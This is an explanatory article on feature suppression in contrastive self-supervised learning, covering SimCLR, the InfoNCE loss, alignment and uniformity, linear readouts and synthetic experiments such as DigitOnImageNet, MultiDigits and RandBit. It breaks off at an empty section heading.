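# Feature suppression and shortcut learning in self-supervised contrastive learning

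## How contrastive learning works and what it means to suppress a feature

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a neural network on unlabeled data by building a training task from the data alone. The training program makes two altered copies of each input, such as two different crops of one photograph, and adjusts the network until copies of the same input produce similar outputs and copies of different inputs produce dissimilar ones. The task is only a means of training the network, which engineers then reuse for jobs where labels are scarce, such as medical imaging.

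*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces the first contrastive loss to 1993. Researchers first used such losses to teach networks to tell whether two inputs came from the same class, which required knowing the classes. Newer methods avoid this requirement by randomly altering inputs to create matching pairs, and they use deeper networks.

When a pair is manufactured by cropping a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the two crops share the dog, the lawn, the light and the overall mix of colours. Any of these might be enough to match the crops. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, call such features competing features, and give "color distribution" and "object class" as an example. Networks often encode one competing feature and leave out another that a later task needs. Researchers call this feature suppression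 and disagree about its cause.

### One training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple design that later studies of feature suppression used in their experiments.

Each SimCLR training step starts with a batch of N images (4,096 by default). The program makes two copies of each image and applies a separately drawn augmentation to each copy. An augmentation is a random alteration, and SimCLR's combines cropping (with the crop resized to full size), colour distortion and blur. The two altered copies, or views, form a positive pair. The 2(N − 1) views of the other images in the batch (8,190 by default) serve as negatives regardless of what those images show, so two photographs of spaniels in the same batch count as negatives for each other.

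Each view then passes through the encoder, here a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional image network), which turns it into a list of 2,048 numbers called the representation, which later tasks will use. The projection head, a much smaller network with one hidden layer, maps the representation to an embedding of 128 numbers. The program rescales each embedding to length 1, which puts it on the surface of a sphere, and measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program uses these similarities to compute the loss, a single number that is low when positives are much more similar than negatives. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the encoder and the head to lower the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

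After training, the head is discarded, even though the loss is computed only from its output, the embedding. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the representation beat classifiers trained on the embedding by more than 10 percentage points. They suspected that training an embedding to stay the same under augmentation also removes information about whatever the augmentations change, such as the colour or orientation of objects. They added rotation and noise to the training augmentations, then trained small networks to predict, from either layer, which alteration an image had undergone. The networks identified the rotation correctly 67.6% of the time from the representation and 25.6% of the time from the embedding, where chance is 25%. They told noisy images from clean ones correctly 99.5% of the time from the representation and 59.6% of the time from the embedding, where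 chance is 50%.

Much of the suppression happens in the projection head, so a feature can be missing from the embedding (the head's output) but still present in the representation (its input). Any claim that a network has suppressed a feature therefore needs to specify the layer.

### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In their speech experiments, the network processed a stretch of a recording and had to pick its true continuation out of a set of candidates. They treated this as ordinary classification, with the positive as the right answer, and applied cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For one anchor (the view under comparison), one positive and m negatives, the formula is

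$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, $s_i^{-}$ is the similarity between the anchor and the $i$-th negative, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the engineer sets. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If this probability reaches 1, the loss is zero.

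Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and three negatives have 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. The table shows the formula's results at two temperatures.

| Candidate | Similarity | $e^{s/\tau}$ at τ = 0.5 | Probability | $e^{s/\tau}$ at τ = 0.1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 4.95 | 49.8% | 2,981 | 88.0% |
| Negative A | 0.6 | 3.32 | 33.4% | 403 | 11.9% |
| Negative B | 0.1 | 1.22 | 12.3% | 2.72 | 0.08% |
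| Negative C | −0.4 | 0.45 | 4.5% | 0.02 | 0.0005% |
| Loss | | 0.697 | | 0.128 | |

The two losses can't be compared with each other because the temperature rescales the similarities, but the probabilities of the negatives can. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient for each negative and finds it proportional to this probability, so the table also shows how hard one training step pushes each negative away from the anchor. At τ = 0.5, negative A receives two thirds of the total push and the other two negatives share the rest. At τ = 0.1, negative A receives more than 99%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives whose current embeddings are most similar to the anchor's.

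Van den Oord and colleagues also proved that log N minus the loss, where N is now the number of candidates, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things compared (roughly, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). This is why contrastive learning is often said to maximise the information its views share, though that slightly overstates the result. With four candidates, as in the table, the bound can't exceed log 4, which is two bits, however good the encoder is. A bound on the amount of shared information also doesn't determine which of the shared features supply it.

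### Alignment and uniformity

Taking the logarithm of the fraction splits the loss in two:

$$\ell = -\frac{s^{+}}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s^{+}/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i^{-}/\tau}\Big)$$

In the worked example at τ = 0.5 this is −1.6 + 2.297 = 0.697. More similar positives lower the left-hand term. Less similar negatives lower the right-hand one. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave the two effects their names and worked out what happens as the number of negatives grows without limit. Up to a constant, and in the notation of Robinson and colleagues, the loss then becomes

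$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^{+})\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^{+}}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\, e^{f(x^{+})^{\top} f(x^{-})/\tau}$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of view $x$, $x^{+}$ is its positive, $x^{-}$ is a random negative and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The squared distance measures alignment, and it falls to zero when both views of every image land on the same spot. The logarithm measures uniformity, and it reaches its minimum when the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere. If an encoder can achieve both perfectly, it minimises the loss.

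An encoder can achieve perfect alignment by mapping every image to the same point, and Wang and Isola's encoders did this when they weighted alignment far above uniformity. Scattering views over the sphere at random could give perfect uniformity, even if two crops of the same dog landed on opposite sides. In their experiments, optimising only one of the two properties made the other worse, and accuracy on later tasks also fell.

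Alignment and uniformity are not defined in terms of image content, such as dogs or colours. An encoder that arranges photographs only by colour is aligned and uniform if the colours vary enough to fill the sphere and both views of each photograph keep the same colours. An encoder that arranges the same photographs by a different feature is also aligned and uniform if that feature meets the same conditions. Researchers therefore need a test other than the loss to find out which encoder a training run has produced.

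### The linear readout

The usual test of how well a representation holds a feature is a linear readout. The researcher freezes the encoder, drops the projection head, trains a linear classifier on the representation using labels for the feature, such as object class, and measures its accuracy on new images. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, Chen and colleagues got 69.3% with a ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a version four times as wide, which matched a standard-width ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout.

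The classifier is linear because a large one could compute the feature itself from other information in the representation, and its accuracy would then be a poor measure of the encoder. A linear classifier can only weigh and add the numbers it receives, so the feature must already be there in a fairly explicit form. A linear test also suits representations that lie on a sphere. Wang and Isola point out that if the members of a class form a tight cluster on the sphere, a linear boundary can separate them from everything else.

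The linear readout also shows that a network can improve at the contrastive task without learning a better representation. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR at several temperatures. At τ = 0.05, the network picked the right positive 90.5% of the time and the linear readout reached 59.7% accuracy. At τ = 0.1, the network picked the right positive only 87.8% of the time, but the readout reached 64.4%. When they left out the step that rescales embeddings to length 1, accuracy on the contrastive task rose to as much as 92.1%, while readout accuracy dropped to about 57%.

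The linear readout has two weaknesses that matter for claims about suppression, the first being that it can miss a feature that is present. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise phones, the basic sounds of speech, from their network's output and got 64.6% accuracy. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on phone labels from the start. Most of the gap between the linear classifier and the label-trained network therefore came from information that their network held in a form no linear classifier could use.

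Readout accuracy can also overstate what an encoder learned in training. An untrained network with random weights reached 27.6% on the same 41-class task, so a good deal of the relevant information remains available even when the encoder has learned nothing. The amount varies by feature, and Robinson and colleagues note that a randomly initialised encoder already gives high readout accuracy for colour. A readout score is most informative when compared with the score of an untrained network and, if possible, with that of a nonlinear classifier.

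A readout also tests only one feature. The speech network that reached 64.6% on phones reached 97.4% on the identity of the speaker. ImageNet accuracy is an average over one kind of label, and a network could lose texture or small background objects without changing it much. Work on suppression therefore relies on artificial images whose features the experimenter controls. In one such set, Trifeature, each image has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, and each feature has its own readout.

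### Suppressing and distinguishing, defined

Robinson and colleagues define suppression formally. They assume that the world has n features, whose values are drawn independently, each from its own set of possible values. A function g turns the list of values z into an image x = g(z), and no two lists give the same image. The encoder f maps the image to a point on the unit sphere.

Now choose some set of features S and hold them at fixed values $z^S$ while all the others vary. The resulting images land on the sphere in a cloud of points, with some distribution $\mu(\cdot \mid z^S)$. Then:

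- f *suppresses* S if $\mu(\cdot \mid z^S) = \mu(\cdot \mid \bar z^S)$ for every two values $z^S$ and $\bar z^S$. Changing the feature leaves the cloud exactly as it was.
- f *distinguishes* S if, for every two different values, $\mu(\cdot \mid z^S)$ and $\mu(\cdot \mid \bar z^S)$ have disjoint support. The clouds occupy separate regions and never overlap.

For example, take images of four shapes (triangle, square, cross, star) in four colours, with all sixteen combinations equally common, and let the sphere be a circle. A *colour encoder* puts every red image at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°. The images of each shape are split evenly over those four points. All four shapes therefore have the same distribution on the circle, so the encoder suppresses shape. It distinguishes colour because each colour has its own point.

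A *two-feature encoder* could instead use colour to set the quarter of the circle and shape to set the position within that quarter, with triangles at 10°, squares at 30°, crosses at 50° and stars at 70° past its start. Each combination of colour and shape then has its own point, so the encoder distinguishes both features.

A linear readout on the colour encoder classifies colour perfectly and shape at chance, 25%. Any other classifier would also be at chance on shape, because a strictly suppressed feature leaves no trace in the output. On the two-feature encoder, a linear readout again classifies colour perfectly but does poorly on shape. The four triangle points are equally spaced around the circle, so they surround its centre, as do the four points of every other shape. Straight boundaries cannot separate groups that all surround the same point. As in the speech result, the encoder distinguishes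 a feature, here shape, that the linear readout fails to recover.

An encoder can also fall between the two definitions, neither suppressing a feature nor distinguishing it. If the colour encoder put red triangles at 10° instead of 0° and left everything else in place, the triangles' cloud would differ from the squares' cloud, so the encoder would no longer suppress shape. It wouldn't distinguish shape either, because yellow triangles and yellow squares would still share a point. Most real networks are presumably somewhere in between. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of distinguishing is strong and that weaker versions may suit other purposes. They used it to prove that optimal encoders of both kinds exist. In their experiments, and in most discussion of the subject, suppression is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it is a low readout score for a feature that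 other training settings do capture.

Under this definition, whether an encoder suppresses a feature depends on whether the features are independent in the data. If most triangles were red, the colour encoder would place most triangles at 0°, so it would formally no longer suppress shape, even though it responds only to colour. Features in photographs are usually correlated like this, as when cows appear with green grass. An encoder can also respond to a feature and still suppress it. For example, if the four colours and four shapes are each numbered 0 to 3, an encoder could add an image's two numbers and place the image at that many quarter-turns. Images of any one shape would still spread evenly over the same four points, so the shape could not be recovered from the output, and the encoder would formally suppress it. The same argument applies to colour, even though every output depends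 on both features.

### Suppression, shortcuts and collapse

Papers in this area use several related terms, sometimes loosely. Feature suppression is the loss of a particular feature that the data contain and the encoder could have learned. A shortcut is an easy feature that satisfies the training objective but fails on the intended task. A network can use colour as a shortcut without suppressing shape, as long as it still encodes shape.

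Collapse describes the embeddings as a whole rather than individual features. In complete collapse, which happens under alignment alone, every input gets the same embedding, so all features are lost. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary, but only within a lower-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that negatives prevent complete collapse but leave dimensional collapse possible. The colour encoder above has neither kind of collapse, because its embeddings spread around the whole circle, but it still doesn't encode shape.

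### Three explanations in dispute

Researchers have offered three explanations for why contrastive training suppresses features. These explanations can overlap, and Robinson and colleagues list the optimiser, the architecture and the choice of pairs as separate sources of bias.

- *The loss.* InfoNCE requires only that the encoder tell inputs apart, so a few easy shared features can bring it to its minimum while others go unlearned.
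- *The training process.* Encoders that keep all the features exist and would score just as well, but gradient descent tends to arrive at simple solutions instead.
- *The augmentations.* Whoever chooses the augmentations chooses which features the two views share, and an encoder trained on crops alone can match them by colour because cropping leaves colour nearly untouched.

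## Experiments with competing features

Researchers can't strengthen one feature of ordinary photographs and leave the rest unchanged. Colour and object class both survive cropping, for example, but researchers can't double the colour information in a set of photographs while keeping the same objects. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a feature to existing images. The added feature competes with those already in the image, and the experimenters control how much it varies or how prominent it is. They test each feature with its own linear readout from the representation, as in SimCLR, so a low score doesn't merely reflect what the projection head discards.

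### DigitOnImageNet

The added feature in DigitOnImageNet is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of the numerals 0 to 9. Chen and colleagues chose one digit for each ImageNet photograph, added copies of it to the pixels at nine fixed places, and then applied SimCLR's usual augmentations. Because the copies are spread over the picture, most crops should contain at least part of one.

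The experiments varied the number of distinct digits in the training set from none to all 60,000, counting two different handwritten 7s as two digits. The number matters because a feature helps to match views only if it differs between inputs. If every photograph contains the same 7, the positive and all the negatives share it, so encoding it doesn't help identify the positive. With 8 distinct digits and a batch of 1,024 photographs, about 128 others share the anchor's digit on average, so the digit rules out most of the negatives but not all of them. With 60,000, the chance that any other photograph in the batch has the same digit is under 2%, and an encoder that recognised handwriting perfectly could identify almost every positive from the digit alone.

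As the number of distinct digits rose, the readout for digits improved and the readout for ImageNet objects fell steeply. This happened at all three temperatures tested (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. The 2020 version of the paper also reports the contrastive loss during training, which tended to fall as digits were added, so the networks were getting better at their training task while getting worse at recognising objects.

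The rise in digit accuracy is not very informative by itself. The test used all kinds of MNIST digits, and a network trained on only a few of them would probably do badly on the rest even without competing photographs. The fall in object accuracy is stronger evidence because the photographs stayed the same throughout.

To check whether the nine white digits on each photograph hid too much of the objects, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels on the same altered images. Its accuracy hardly changed with the number of distinct digits, so the objects were still recognisable, and a network of the same design could learn them.

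### MultiDigits

A feature can also dominate by being large. Chen and colleagues tested this with MultiDigits, a dataset they added in the 2021 revision. They placed two MNIST digits at random on a blank canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit always measured 20 × 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80 across versions of the dataset. On each version they trained a ResNet-18 once with SimCLR and once with labels, using the same random crops and batches of 1,024 images.

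They then trained a linear classifier for each digit size on canvases that held only one digit, so the large digit couldn't cover the small one or obscure it in the representation.

The table gives the readout accuracy for the small digit, in per cent.

| Size of the other digit | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Supervised | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
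| 30 × 30 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 16.7 |
| 40 × 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 70 × 70 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 99.1 | 16.9 |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

With SimCLR at temperature τ = 0.2, accuracy on the small digit remains high when the second digit is twice as wide, but it drops from 98.3% to 24.9% as the second digit grows from 40 to 60 pixels. At τ = 0.05, the decline starts later and is more gradual, but accuracy still falls to 39.9%. Accuracy on the second digit stays above 97% at every size and both temperatures.

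The lower temperature lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when both digits are small, but raises it by more than sixty points when the other digit is 60 pixels wide. This is plausibly because a low temperature gives extra weight to the most similar negatives. Once the encoder has learned the large digit, these negatives are the canvases whose large digits look alike, and the small digit is one of the few things left to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning the temperature reduces the suppression somewhat but leaves the trend unchanged.

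Without the supervised results in the two right-hand columns, SimCLR's failure could be explained in several other ways. The small digit covers only about 3% of the canvas, random crops often miss it, and a digit 80 pixels wide leaves so little room that the two digits often overlap. But the supervised network trained on the same canvases with the same crops, and its accuracy on the small digit never fell below 99.0%. The information was therefore in the images and a ResNet-18 could extract it, as the definition of feature suppression requires.

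Labels direct a network towards the feature the experimenter cares about, so the supervised baseline's success doesn't prove that the small digit can be learned without labels. But in the top row of the table, where both digits measured 20 × 20, SimCLR learned them to 98.7% with no labels. The small digit's size and its chance of surviving a crop are the same in every row, so neither can explain why SimCLR failed to learn it in later rows.

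A readout from an encoder with random weights identifies the small digit with 16.5% accuracy, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten numerals. The 20.3% accuracy after SimCLR training at τ = 0.2 is less than four points above that of the untrained encoder, so it is only weak evidence that training preserved information about the digit. At τ = 0.05, accuracy is 39.9%, more than twenty points above the untrained encoder, so the suppression there is severe but incomplete.

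The floor also depends on the size of the digit. Random weights give 16.5% for a 20-pixel digit and 29.0% for an 80-pixel one, so the large digit is easier to read even before training. Robinson and colleagues similarly noted high readout scores for colour in untrained encoders. In both cases, the feature that dominates after training is one that the architecture passes on readily from the start. This is only a correlation in a few artificial datasets, but it gives a partial way to define an "easy" feature independently of what the network ends up learning.

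### Crowded images without suppression

Chen and colleagues separately tested whether contrastive learning can cope with images containing several objects. The two-digit results might suggest that it can't, and because SimCLR gives each image a single embedding, one object might be expected to dominate. The canvases held between 1 and 16 digits, all 28 × 28 pixels. In one version the digits fell at random and could overlap. In the other, each digit had its own cell in a 4 × 4 grid. The readout again used canvases with a single digit.

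| Digits per training image | SimCLR, random places | SimCLR, grid | Supervised, random places | Supervised, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| 12 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| 16 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 92.4 |

SimCLR did as well with up to eight digits as with one, while an untrained network scored 18%. Even with sixteen digits, where the grid fills the canvas, its readout reached 98.3%, compared with 92.4% for the supervised network. As the canvas filled up, SimCLR's accuracy fell more with random placement than with the grid, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlap. A crowded image is therefore not enough to cause suppression. The two-digit experiment had fewer objects, and the failure appeared only when they differed greatly in size.

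However, an encoder could pass the equal-sized test by attending to only one digit in each crowded canvas and ignoring the other seven. All the digits are the same kind of object at the same scale, so an encoder that learns to recognise any one of them has learned what it needs for the others, and the readout uses only one digit at a time. The experiment shows that SimCLR can learn good features from crowded images, but it doesn't test whether SimCLR's representation of a crowded image records all the objects in it.

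The same reasoning may explain why SimCLR tolerated moderate differences in size. Cropping and resizing changes the apparent size of everything in the picture, so a 40-pixel digit in one crop will sometimes appear about as large as a 20-pixel digit in another. The encoder could then apply what it learns about one to the other. At 80 pixels, their scales presumably overlap less, and the two digits behave more like separate features.

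Chen and colleagues also looked for local detail in networks trained on real photographs. They took the features that a SimCLR network's intermediate layers compute at each position in an image and grouped them by similarity using K-means. The groups tended to follow parts of objects, such as the facial features of a dog, while groups made from raw pixel colours did not. So a training task that compares whole images still produces features for parts of them, although these examples don't measure how much the network has left out.

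### RandBit

RandBit makes the added feature as easy as possible to learn and allows finer control over how much information it carries. A colour photograph has three channels, which hold the red, green and blue values at each pixel. For each photograph, Chen and colleagues drew a random integer, wrote it in binary, and added each binary digit as an extra channel with the same value at every pixel. For example, 5 is 0101 in four-digit binary, so the four extra channels would be filled with 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively.

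The added bits are unrelated to the photograph's content, and they are identical in its two views because SimCLR's augmentations change only the colour channels. An encoder can read the whole code from a single pixel, whereas recognising a frog takes many layers. Chen and colleagues say that the encoded integer ranges from 1 to log₂(n), which doesn't match their statement that n binary channels carry n bits. The second statement is consistent with the construction, since n binary channels can hold 2ⁿ different codes.

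The researchers added between 0 and 30 bits to three kinds of image: MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, readout accuracy for the objects fell quickly after the first few bits. With fewer than 15 bits, it was already so low that they concluded the encoder was ignoring the colour channels completely. MNIST and ImageNet showed the same pattern. According to their project page, the network learns the added bits quickly and then stops improving, which they connect to a loss that levels off after a few bits.

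The true number of bits needed is, if anything, smaller than the reported number. Chen and colleagues counted the bits in the range from which they drew the integers, but several images can be assigned the same integer by chance. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even giving each one a different integer would take less than 16 bits.

The objection that the added feature damages the picture is also weaker here, because the extra channels leave the red, green and blue values unchanged, whereas a pasted digit changes the photograph's pixels. In the relevant comparison, the same training with no added bits, the encoder learns the objects well.

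Chen and colleagues then tried several changes that might have prevented the failure:

- *Batch size.* On MNIST they used batches of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 images. Larger batches contain more negatives, so the chance that some of them share the anchor's code is higher. The accuracy still collapsed.
- *Stored negatives.* Momentum contrast, or MoCo, keeps embeddings from earlier batches in a queue and reuses them as negatives, which gives far more negatives than one batch can hold. This did not prevent the failure either.
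- *Temperature.* A smaller temperature helped slightly, but it also gave a worse representation when there were no added bits.
- *Model size.* On MNIST, networks of different sizes all suffered from the effect.
- *The form of the loss.* Other contrastive losses failed in the same way as InfoNCE.

The test of other losses needs some explanation, since it affects how widely the result applies. Chen and colleagues wrote the contrastive loss in a general form,

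$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distribution}}$$

which extends the split into alignment and uniformity. The second term can now spread the embeddings out according to any target distribution, and λ sets its weight. InfoNCE is the special case whose target is an even spread over a sphere. To use other targets, such as a cube or a bell-shaped normal distribution, they replaced the logarithmic term with a *sliced Wasserstein distance*. The program draws a batch of points from the target distribution, projects both these points and the embeddings onto randomly chosen lines, sorts the values along each line, and adds up the squared gaps between the two sorted lists. The sum is small when the embeddings are spread out like the target.

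The five losses all work on ordinary CIFAR-10, where they gave readout accuracies between 93.4% and 94.0% with batches of 128 and 800 epochs of training. The failure on RandBit therefore can't be explained by a quirk of the InfoNCE formula. It could still come from something the whole family of losses shares, or from the training process or the augmentations, since every version was trained by gradient descent on views that shared the bits exactly. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was barely affected on MNIST, so the damage is not universal among methods that learn without labels.

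### Repetition by other groups

Researchers who disagree about the cause of feature suppression accept that it happens. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute it to the simplicity bias of gradient descent and cite the work of Chen and colleagues among the observations a theory must explain. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, start from a very similar phenomenon but attribute it to the loss.

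Li and colleagues report the reverse of the DigitOnImageNet result on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, where each image has an MNIST digit in front of a background object from a collection of natural photographs. Contrastive methods learn the background object and neglect the digit. Which feature the network learns depends on how the images are put together and which views it has to match, so a ranking of features by difficulty in one dataset can't be carried over to another.

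Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, ran an independent test on a dataset modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. They added an MNIST digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel and trained a ResNet-18. With SimCLR, the readout reached 99% accuracy for the digits and 10% for the photographed objects, no better than guessing among ten classes. With MoCo-v2, which adds several improvements from SimCLR to momentum contrast, it reached 98% for the digits and 77% for the objects.

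The SimCLR result is as strong as any in the original experiments. The MoCo-v2 result is harder to reconcile with them, since stored negatives had made no useful difference on RandBit. A handwritten digit is harder to encode than a constant channel, which may make the encoder more likely to use the photograph. MoCo-v2 also differs from SimCLR in ways other than its supply of negatives. Zhang and colleagues treat the 77% as a milder case of the same problem, given how simple the images are. At the least, the complete loss of a feature under SimCLR is a poor predictor of how much another contrastive method will lose on the same data.

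They also trained both methods on Trifeature, whose images are not made by pasting one image onto another. SimCLR's readout reached 100% for colour, 92% for texture and 44% for shape, while MoCo-v2's reached 100%, 99% and 85%. Shape came last both times, but SimCLR's 44% is still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Suppression was partial, unlike the near-total losses in RandBit and in the most unequal version of MultiDigits.

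The main weakness of the evidence is that it is artificial. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are "not fully realistic" and add that competing features are very hard to control in large collections of real photographs. They also focused on methods with explicit negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, still cites their datasets as the demonstration of suppression and notes that this demonstration relied on manipulating the inputs.

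The three datasets differ in how artificial they are. RandBit adds a feature that identifies almost every image, is present at every pixel and is never changed by augmentation. No ordinary photograph contains anything like it, so RandBit is best read as a limiting case. DigitOnImageNet is less artificial because its digits undergo the same crops and colour changes as the photographs. MultiDigits is the least artificial, since real pictures often contain both large and small objects. On that dataset, SimCLR continued to represent the small digit until the other digit was more than twice as wide.

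## The view that the contrastive loss is to blame

The variational autoencoder showed little suppression when trained on the same RandBit images as SimCLR, which suggests that the contrastive loss may be to blame. Chen and colleagues, Robinson and colleagues and Li and colleagues all trace suppression to properties of the loss, but they disagree about how close a suppressing encoder comes to minimising it. Chen and colleagues argue that it comes very close, because a few bits of shared information are enough to nearly minimise the loss. Robinson and colleagues prove that it can achieve as low a loss as any other encoder. Li and colleagues argue that it stays slightly above the minimum, at a point where training gets stuck. The disagreement matters in practice because better optimisation can help only if the encoder hasn't already reached the minimum.

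### Saturation after a few bits

The uniformity term of the loss falls as the embeddings spread out. Chen and colleagues tested how much information an encoder must encode before this term stops falling. They made 32 × 32 images that contained only k random bits, each stored as a constant channel, and trained a ResNet-18 with a 64-number embedding on the uniformity term alone, without augmentations. The term levelled off after a few bits, and training beyond 400 epochs made little difference. Each further bit the encoder could use required about twice the batch size. They estimate that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images. The sliced Wasserstein version of the term levelled off too.

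A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose the loss compares each anchor with its positive and with one view of each of the n − 1 other images in the batch. The encoder reads k shared bits perfectly and ignores everything else, and the temperature is so low that images with different codes add almost nothing to the sum. On average (n − 1)/2ᵏ other images have the anchor's code, and the encoder can't tell them from the positive. The remaining loss is then at most about

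$$\ln\Big(1+\frac{n-1}{2^{k}}\Big)$$

| Shared bits used | Remaining loss, n = 1,024 | Remaining loss, n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 6.93 | 10.40 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 6.93 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 3.50 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

With a batch of 1,024 images and 15 bits, learning everything else about the images could lower the loss by only 0.03. The gradient is also small, because the positive already has about 97% of the probability. Making the batch 32 times as large raises the remaining loss to 0.69, but five more bits bring it back down to 0.03.

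This may be why batch size made so little difference on RandBit. The largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried on MNIST was eight times the smallest, so by this calculation it should tolerate only three more bits.

The loss saturates sooner at higher temperatures. Similarities can't exceed 1, so at τ = 0.5 the positive's term in the sum is only about 7.4 times that of a negative at right angles to the anchor. With 1,023 negatives, no encoder can bring the loss below about 4.9. An encoder that uses five bits and places the 32 codes as far apart as possible reaches about 5.1, which is more than nine tenths of the way from chance to the best possible loss. This fits the MultiDigits results, where the small digit survived longer at the lower temperature.

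The argument has two gaps. At low temperatures, half of the initial loss remains after the encoder learns five added bits, so saturation should still be weak after the first few, yet object accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped quickly at that point. Saturation can explain why an encoder fails to learn a second feature, but it doesn't explain why the encoder learns the added bits before the object class. ImageNet's 1,000 object classes carry about ten bits, so an encoder that learned the classes first would have little to gain from learning the added bits.

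### Suppression at the exact minimum

Robinson and colleagues prove a stronger claim in their Proposition 1. For any feature j, there is an encoder that suppresses j and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss.

The proof constructs the two encoders. It assumes that the features are independent and that each is uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. It also assumes that views of different images never coincide, that there are infinitely many negatives, and that the encoder can be any function, even one that a network could not learn.

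Suppose that colour and shape are two such features. The first encoder outputs the image's colour, which is already a point on a sphere of the right dimension and can serve as the embedding directly. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Both views of an image have the same colour, so they receive the same embedding and the alignment term is zero.
2. Colours are uniformly distributed, so the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. By a theorem of Wang and Isola, this minimises the uniformity term.
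3. Both terms are at their minimum, so the encoder is optimal. Because colour is independent of shape, triangles and squares have the same distribution on the sphere, and the encoder suppresses shape.
4. A second encoder outputs shape in the same way. It is optimal for the same reasons, and it distinguishes shape.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the possibility of suppression is "built into the loss" and doesn't simply result from poor optimisation. Their proposition proves only that the loss permits suppression. The encoder that retains shape information scores as well as the one that suppresses it, so something other than the loss must determine which one training finds.

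The proof relies heavily on the assumption of uniform features. Trifeature has only ten colours, so an encoder that used colour alone would place every image at one of ten points. These points don't cover a sphere evenly, so the encoder can't be optimal.

An encoder that uses only colour can still come fairly close to the lowest possible loss. In a SimCLR batch of 512 images, each anchor has 1,022 negatives, of which about 102 share its colour. By the same kind of calculation as before, at τ = 0.5 the loss is 6.9 at chance and about 4.9 at best. The colour-only encoder can reach about 5.3, which is four fifths of the way from chance to the best loss. So for features with few values, the two encoders in Proposition 1 do not have exactly the same loss, and the size of the difference depends on saturation.

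*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) has a related construction that uses a finite number of negatives and doesn't need uniform features. Each class consists of many pairs of inputs. The encoder maps the two inputs in a pair to opposite points on a sphere, with different pairs at right angles. The embeddings of each class therefore average to zero, so a classifier that compares inputs with class averages does no better than chance.

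The contrastive loss of this encoder is nevertheless close to the lowest value possible for embeddings of that length, because the embeddings of any two distinct inputs are at right angles or opposite and, if there are enough pairs, the anchor rarely appears among its own negatives. The construction needs an embedding with many dimensions and assumes no augmentation, so the positive is an exact copy of the anchor. Every input also has its own point, so a nonlinear classifier could recover the class. This encoder distinguishes the classes under Robinson and colleagues' definition, so the example concerns features that are hard to read out rather than missing.

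### Lower loss, worse readout

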